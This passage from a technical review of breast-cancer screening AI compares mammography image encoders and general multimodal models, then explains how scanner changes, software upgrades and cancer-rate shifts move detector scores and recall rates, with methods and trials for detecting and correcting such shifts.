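| DINOv3 | Ordinary photographs | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| RAD-DINO | General radiology | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |
| RayDINO | General radiology | 0.609 | 0.842 | 0.597 |
| DINOv2-EMBED | Photographs, then mammograms | 0.612 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | Photographs, then mammograms | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
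| MAE-EMBED | Photographs, then mammograms | 0.523 | 0.776 | 0.526 |
| VersaMammo | Mammograms | 0.559 | 0.853 | 0.581 |
| BioMedCLIP | Medical images with text | 0.609 | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| UniMedCLIP | Medical images with text | 0.612 | 0.845 | 0.594 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical images with text | 0.604 | 0.853 | 0.659 |
| Mammo-CLIP | Mammograms with text | 0.628 | 0.852 | 0.638 |
| GLAM | Mammograms with text | 0.581 | 0.857 | 0.610 |
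| MaMA | Mammograms with text | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms with text | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |

The two encoders that did best on cancer, MaMA and Mammo-FM, were both trained on mammograms with text. On average, the seven encoders trained with text had an AUC of 0.651 for cancer, compared with 0.601 for the eight trained on images alone. Without MaMA and Mammo-FM, the average for encoders trained with text drops to 0.625, well below the AUC of DINOv3, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

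Training DINOv3 further on EMBED lowered its AUC for cancer from 0.677 to 0.626 and for BI-RADS from 0.635 to 0.601, and raised its AUC for density by only 0.005. This is the benchmark's cleanest comparison because both versions start from the same network. The drop may be because EMBED comes mostly from one model of scanner, so the encoder may have lost some of the broad range of features it learned from photographs.

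EMBED can't be the whole explanation, since MaMA was also trained on it. MaMA's training added sentences made from recorded data such as density and BI-RADS category, and its AUC for cancer was 0.718. But GLAM was also trained on EMBED with text and reached only 0.610, so text may help, but it doesn't guarantee a good encoder. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), which introduced VersaMammo, reports that VersaMammo fell well behind MaMA at answering questions about mammograms from outside datasets. The paper attributes this to the model's lack of large-scale training on images with text.

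All these scores measure what a linear classifier can extract from fixed features. Nguyen and colleagues point out that retraining the whole network could give better results, and it could also change the ranking.

### Why the averages are hard to read

For BI-RADS and density, the average AUC was 0.092 lower on the outside datasets than on new cases from the training dataset, but for cancer it was 0.017 higher. The encoders are unlikely to work better on data from outside the training dataset, so the outside cancer tests were probably easier on average.

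One reason is that "cancer" means different things in different datasets. VinDr-Mammo has no biopsy results, so Nguyen and colleagues counted BI-RADS category 5 as cancer and categories 1 and 2 as healthy, which leaves out the doubtful cases in between. Other datasets have only coarse labels such as normal, benign and abnormal. Some datasets come from ordinary screening, while 1,310 of the 1,775 exams in the Chinese dataset CMMD show cancer.

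The average also gives every dataset the same weight, so the 113 positive exams in VinDr-Mammo count as much as the 1,284 in OPTIMAM. The published intervals of about ±0.015 come from resampling the cases within these datasets, so they don't measure how much the average would change with a different selection of hospitals.

The average AUCs of MaMA and Mammo-FM for cancer differ by only 0.004, but their results vary by dataset. Mammo-FM did better on OPTIMAM, VinDr-Mammo and CDD-CESM, while MaMA did better on four datasets with more direct or curated cancer labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this reflects the models' training texts. Mammo-FM's real reports concern the outcome of the whole exam, while MaMA's generated sentences may preserve visible abnormalities better. Similarly, MaMA's lead on density may come from the mentions of density in its training text. A hospital choosing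 between the two would learn more from results on the dataset closest to its own patients and equipment than from the average.

### Good transfer without complete invariance

Nguyen and colleagues mapped the features of five encoders, and images from EMBED and VinDr-Mammo remained visibly separate, even for MaMA and Mammo-FM. Together with the 68% scanner accuracy for CF-SimCLR, this is good evidence that an encoder can transfer well without being completely invariant to an image's source.

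It is much weaker evidence against disentanglement. DIM-GCN's encoder can retain hospital information as long as the classifier doesn't receive it. The benchmark also includes no method that separates disease from hospital effects, so it can't show whether separation would have improved MaMA or Mammo-FM. The average loss of 0.092 on BI-RADS and density leaves room for improvement.

More importantly, each classifier was trained on a single dataset, so it could not learn that images from one dataset are more often malignant than images from another. The shortcut in the two-hospital example arises only when a developer pools data from hospitals with different cancer rates. Dataset information that was harmless in this benchmark could become a shortcut if a classifier using the same encoder were trained on pooled data.

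Some of the visible structure may also reflect real differences in breast density. About 77% of the VinDr-Mammo images in the benchmark have density C, compared with 40% of those from EMBED. An encoder that captured density perfectly and encoded no scanner information would still place the two datasets differently on the map. Forcing them to overlap would damage the density information, for the same reason that DANN fails when cancer rates differ.

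Comparing CF-SimCLR with SimCLR+ is more informative because they differ only in how the images are paired. Less scanner information was associated with better density results on rare scanners and small labelled datasets. This supports partial removal of scanner effects, at least for density.

### General models that accept images

General multimodal models, which answer questions about all kinds of images and text, have the broadest pretraining. Researchers have tested several of them on mammograms without further training.

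In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on four public mammogram datasets. It answered questions about malignancy correctly 52.8% of the time on EMBED, 35.0% on INbreast, 55.0% on CMMD and 58.2% on CBIS-DDSM. They cite an accuracy of 82.3% for Mammo-CLIP on EMBED, although the test conditions differed. On BI-RADS categories, GPT-5 scored 69.3% on CBIS-DDSM but only 36.9% on INbreast. Differences like this are hard to attribute to the scanner because a general model may have seen some public datasets during training, a risk that Florea and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 is also no longer current.

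*From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (Abbasian Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with three radiologists on images from 179 women in CDD-CESM. On the ordinary mammograms, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Muse Spark had AUCs for malignancy between 0.656 and 0.728, while the radiologists' AUCs were between 0.805 and 0.883. When the models also received a hand-drawn outline of each lesion, their AUCs rose to between 0.759 and 0.874. Finding the lesion seems to be a large part of the difficulty, but the outline also shows the shape of the mass, which may have made it easier to judge. Because the study used only one dataset, it can't measure how performance changes between hospitals.

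Smaller open models did worse. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on images from RSNA and EMBED. All four predicted the BI-RADS category less accurately than always choosing the most common one would have. The best, MedGemma-4B, was right 42.4% of the time on RSNA, where the most common category made up 59.4% of cases. The models' stated confidence did not fall when Nam and colleagues replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, or left it out, so a hospital could not use that confidence to detect images a model cannot read.

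The image encoder may not be the weak part of MedGemma-4B. MedSigLIP, the encoder from the MedGemma family, had an average AUC of 0.853 for density in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, close to the best result. MedGemma-4B chose the right density for only 33.9% of the RSNA images, while always choosing the most common density would have been right for 42.6%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the encoder's features probably contain more information about density than the model's answers do.

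## Testing a model at a new hospital and adjusting it there

A developer who claims to have separated disease features from hospital effects has to test the model on images from hospitals that were not in the training data, and check how well the disease features still predict which hospital an image came from. A hospital that wants to use the model also needs to know whether the model's threshold works on the local scanners, because some models keep a high AUC at a new site but flag far too many women for recall.

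### Holding out whole hospitals

With images from four hospitals, the developer can hold out each one in turn for testing, as in the DIM-GCN experiments. The developer must choose settings, such as the strength of a penalty, without using the test hospital's images. One way is to train on two of the other three hospitals and check the results on the third, repeat this until each of the three has been left out once, and keep the settings with the best average result. The developer then retrains on all three and tests once on the fourth. Comparing ten settings takes 30 training runs for each test hospital, or 120 in total, plus four final runs.

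Moffett and colleagues tested IAIA-BL on images from Emory, but Emory was not a completely unseen hospital because they had already used images from another 100 patients there to tune how wide a border to leave around each mass. This probably made little difference, since they ended up with the same 100-pixel border as at Duke.

Each hospital's result needs its own confidence interval, and a useful interval takes a lot of data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Google cancer detector in the British screening programme. It estimates that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 exams. By comparison, the smallest test split in the DIM-GCN experiments had 70 masses.

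Some measures change between hospitals even when the classifier works equally well. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives the example of a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the share of malignant cases drops from 50% to 10%, its Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well predictions correlate with the truth, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC avoid this problem if the developer calculates them within each hospital rather than on pooled cases.

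### Guessing the hospital from the disease features

To check whether the disease features contain hospital information, the developer freezes the encoder, computes the features for images from several hospitals, and trains a linear classifier to predict the hospital from the features. If they contain no hospital information, the classifier will do no better on new patients than always naming the largest hospital. Repeating the test with shuffled hospital labels shows how much better it could do by chance. A linear classifier can miss information stored nonlinearly, so a small neural network is worth trying too.

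For DIM-GCN, this means predicting the hospital from $a$ and $s$. Predicting it from $z$ would be uninformative because the irrelevant encoder receives the hospital's identity as input. The useful test for $z$ is whether it predicts the diagnosis within a single hospital.

Correctly guessing the hospital from a model's features doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of cases, with 80% malignant at one and 20% at the other. A feature that perfectly recorded only the diagnosis would identify the hospital 80% of the time. Testing malignant and benign cases separately removes this effect, because the feature is the same for every case in each group and so can't improve on always naming the hospital that supplied most of that group.

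Patients with the same diagnosis can still differ between hospitals. In the density experiment by Hickman and colleagues, women with Siemens images were 62.0 years old on average, compared with 59.4 for women with GE images. The densest quarter of the Siemens group had at least 11.5% dense tissue, compared with 9.05% for the GE group. A feature that measured only breast density would therefore predict the scanner better than chance. The developer can compare women of similar age and density, but can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

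Hospital information in the features may also be harmless if the classifier does not use it, as the results for pretrained encoders suggest. A more direct test compares the cancer scores of a real image and its counterfactual in another scanner's style, provided that the counterfactual preserves the lesions.

### The same ranking with far more recalls

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for healthy women and 2.5 for women with cancer. The AUC is 0.96, and a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of healthy women and 80% of women with cancer. The table shows what happens among 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, if a new scanner raises or lowers every score by 1 and nobody changes the threshold.

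| Scores | AUC | Healthy women recalled | Cancers caught | Share of all women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 0.96 | 496 | 64 | 5.6% |
| New scanner, 1 higher | 0.96 | 2,574 | 77 | 26.5% |
| New scanner, 1 lower | 0.96 | 41 | 35 | 0.8% |

The ranking is identical in all three rows. With the higher scores, the detector catches 13 more cancers but also raises more than 2,000 extra false alarms. With the lower scores, it misses more than half of the cancers. Moving the threshold by 1 in the same direction as the scores restores the original results exactly.

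### A software upgrade in Scotland

Something similar happened with Mia, a commercial cancer detector made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, in the Grampian region of Scotland. Researchers ran it on 55,916 routine screening exams from 2016 to 2019. Its AUC was 0.95, but at the threshold its developer had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Mia's training data included images from Hologic machines, but nobody had previously evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions, the Hologic machine used in Grampian.

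Kheiron then used 16,204 of the exams, including 200 confirmed cancers, to set a local threshold. With this threshold, the monthly recall rate rose suddenly on four of the five machines. Each rise coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, first local threshold | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

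The upgrade is by far the most likely cause, because the four machines received it at different times, Mia itself didn't change, and the human readers' recall rate stayed about the same.

Mia therefore needed a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it, compared with 0.11 originally. On the exams not set aside for choosing thresholds, this reduced the recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. Sensitivity to the cancers found at screening fell from 98.3% to 91.4%. The first human reader caught 86.1% of these cancers with a recall rate of 5.4%, so even with the new thresholds, Mia would have raised many more false alarms than a radiologist.

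Hickman and colleagues discuss this result and warn that a model may fail to generalise between software versions as well as between manufacturers. Testing a model at several hospitals before deployment can't rule out such a failure, because a hospital may upgrade its software later.

### Resetting the threshold from the recall rate

Grampian's correction required confirmed cancers, which take a long time to collect. Kelly and colleagues instead used the recall rate to adjust Google's detector, which they ran at 12 screening sites in London in the winter of 2023–24. The detector's output did not affect anyone's care. They had set its thresholds on data mostly from 2016, and after about two weeks they raised them to bring the recall rate closer to the first human reader's.

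| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, initial threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Detector, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The first service just met it, while the second was still 5.3 points above. As in Scotland, the AUC did not reveal the problem, since it was 0.98 both in London and in the earlier retrospective test.

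The scanner was probably part of the cause. In the retrospective test, the detector recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. But Kelly and colleagues found that human readers had become more specific since 2016 and that the mix of cases had changed, so they could not attribute the whole difference to equipment.

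Recall rates are useful for monitoring because they respond quickly to shifts in a model's scores. In the example with normal distributions, a site that screens 250 women a week would normally recall about 14. That number would jump to 66 if scores rose by 1 and drop to 2 if they fell by 1. The number of cancers caught would change only from 1.6 a week to 1.9 or 0.9, a difference that could take months to notice.

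Smaller changes are harder to spot, and Kelly and colleagues saw large week-to-week variation in London. Comparing the detector with human readers also assumes that the new equipment doesn't affect their performance. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports a 2025 study led by William Lotter in which the settings used to take a mammogram affected radiologists' performance as well as the AI's.

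### Aligning the scores without labels

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, several of whom work for Kheiron, correct a model's scores instead of its threshold. Their method, unsupervised prediction alignment (UPA), applies histogram matching to the scores rather than to pixels. It replaces each score from the new scanner with the score at the same percentile on a reference scanner, where the threshold works.

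If the new scanner adds 1 to every score, this procedure subtracts 1. It can also correct more complicated changes, such as when a scanner raises low scores more than high ones. It doesn't need diagnoses, and it doesn't change the order of the cases, so the AUC stays the same.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on British mammograms and set its threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity on images from Hologic scanners. They then tested it on three other makes of scanner, using 1,000 unlabelled cases from each to fit the correction. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

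| Scanner | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto (Hungary) | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens (United Kingdom) | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE (United Kingdom) | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment greatly improved the model's performance on the Giotto images. On the Siemens and GE images, it restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity without improving their sum. Restoring the balance still matters to a clinic that chose its threshold for that balance, but the result shows that a shift in scores doesn't always cause a large loss in overall performance. An index of 0.65 is also modest. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both are about 83%, so the model would flag about one in six images without cancer.

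About 250 cases from the new scanner were enough for the correction to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and results were close to their best with 500. Many screening sites collect 500 cases within days. In simulations, Roschewitz and colleagues refitted the correction every week for each scanner, using the previous two weeks of exams. When they sharpened the images to imitate a software upgrade, the balance recovered quickly. This is a realistic test, because *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* describes Hologic images as emphasising sharp features the most and Siemens images the least.

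Medical device rules limit how far a hospital can automate this adjustment. Regulators approve a device with particular settings, and UPA changes its behavior without anyone checking the result against diagnoses. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, current rules let a manufacturer agree on a "change protocol" with the regulator in advance, with human oversight. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so someone can look for other causes.

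### When the cancer rate has changed too

Alignment assumes that cancer is about as common at the new site as in the reference data. Suppose a hospital moves the detector from screening to a clinic for women with symptoms, where 30% have cancer. The scanner is the same, so the scores need no correction, and the uncorrected detector would catch 80% of the cancers.

UPA would match the clinic's scores to the screening scores anyway. In the screening data, 5.6% of women scored above the threshold, so after alignment 5.6% of the clinic's patients would too. Even if all of them had cancer, the detector would catch at most 5.6 of the 30 cancers in every 100 patients, or 19%. Resetting the threshold to keep the recall rate constant would fail in the same way.

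Small differences in cancer rates do much less harm. If the rate doubled from 8 to 16 per 1,000 women, aligning the scores would reduce sensitivity only from 80% to about 79%, so the assumption is reasonable for similar screening programmes. If the new cancer rate is known, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend resampling the reference cases to match it before aligning the scores.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes methods that estimate a new disease rate from unlabelled data and a table of the model's past errors, and warns that they depend on assumptions of their own. In the simplest version, with $r$ for the share of women recalled, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the estimated cancer rate is

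$$\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

For the scanner that added 1 to every score, $r$ is 0.265, $s$ is 0.80 and $f$ is 0.05, which gives an estimated cancer rate of about 29%, although the true rate is still 0.8%. The formula treats sensitivity and the false-positive rate as unchanged, so it attributes all the extra recalls to cancer. Adjusting the predicted probabilities for this supposed rise in cancer would raise them further.

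### Telling a new scanner from a new cancer rate

A hospital needs to know what has changed before it corrects anything. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to identify the change without diagnoses. The method compares the model's outputs and the features of the images with reference data. The features come from a separate encoder, which was trained without labels and so wasn't trained to focus on the diagnosis.

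A statistical test first checks whether the outputs or the features have changed. If either has, the software estimates the new disease rate, resamples the reference cases to match it, and compares the features again. If the features no longer differ, the software attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, the images have changed, and the software checks the outputs to decide whether prevalence has changed too. A difference in outputs that disappears after resampling indicates that both have changed.

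Roschewitz and colleagues tested the detection and identification of dataset shifts on mammograms from EMBED. They used a density classifier, so "prevalence" here means the mix of density categories. They created acquisition shifts by changing the proportions of images from six scanners. With 250 exams, a test on the outputs alone detected 25% of these shifts, while tests on features from trained encoders detected at least 80%. The full method identified more than 80% of the acquisition shifts. When the scanners and the density mix changed together, the method recognised both changes 79% of the time.

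Detecting a change in the cancer rate would be much harder. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, 250 exams contain about two cancers, and doubling the rate would add only two more.

The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest combining it with recorded information such as patients' ages. A record of scanner models and software versions would help too. In Grampian, researchers traced the jump in recalls to the upgrade by reading the information stored with each image.

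### What the clinical trials can show

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. In the AI group, the detector assigned each exam to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas for them. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam without AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
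|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The higher sensitivity was statistically significant. Although the difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, it met the trial's criterion for showing that AI support was no worse.

The trial is strong evidence that the detector helped at the sites where it was tested. Randomisation makes the two groups of women comparable, but the trial used only one scanner model, so it can't show how well the detector would work on another. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that the four sites were all in southwest Sweden and used GE's Senographe Pristina scanner with one version of one detector (Transpara 1.7.0). They list the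 single scanner vendor and single AI vendor as limitations.

The trial contains a small sign that the scores had shifted. Transpara's developer had calibrated its scores from 1 to 10 so that about a tenth of exams would receive each score, but only 7.2% received a 10. The cut-off meant to mark the top 1% of exams marked 1.2%. A constant shift would have moved both shares in the same direction, so the distribution must have differed in shape from the one expected. Differences in the women or the images could have caused this.

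The way the trial used AI made such errors less harmful. Exams that scored 10 went to two radiologists, but the score alone did not trigger a recall, and the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of women in the AI group. If a software upgrade had raised the scores, it might mainly have given radiologists more work. Lower scores would have been more dangerous, because some exams with cancer would have gone to one radiologist instead of two, without highlighted areas.

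Larger studies cover more sites but have other weaknesses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, at similar recall rates. However, they chose when to use the AI, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the higher detection rate. The combined figures also don't show how much the benefit varied between sites.

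The retrospective test by Kelly and colleagues is more informative about transfer. It covered 115,973 women at five British services, one of which used only Siemens machines and two only Hologic. Over 39 months of follow-up, the detector had higher sensitivity than the first reader (54.1% against 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). It performed well at all five services, but Kelly and colleagues had chosen a separate threshold for each using earlier local data. The result therefore supports using one network at several hospitals, but not using one threshold at all of them.
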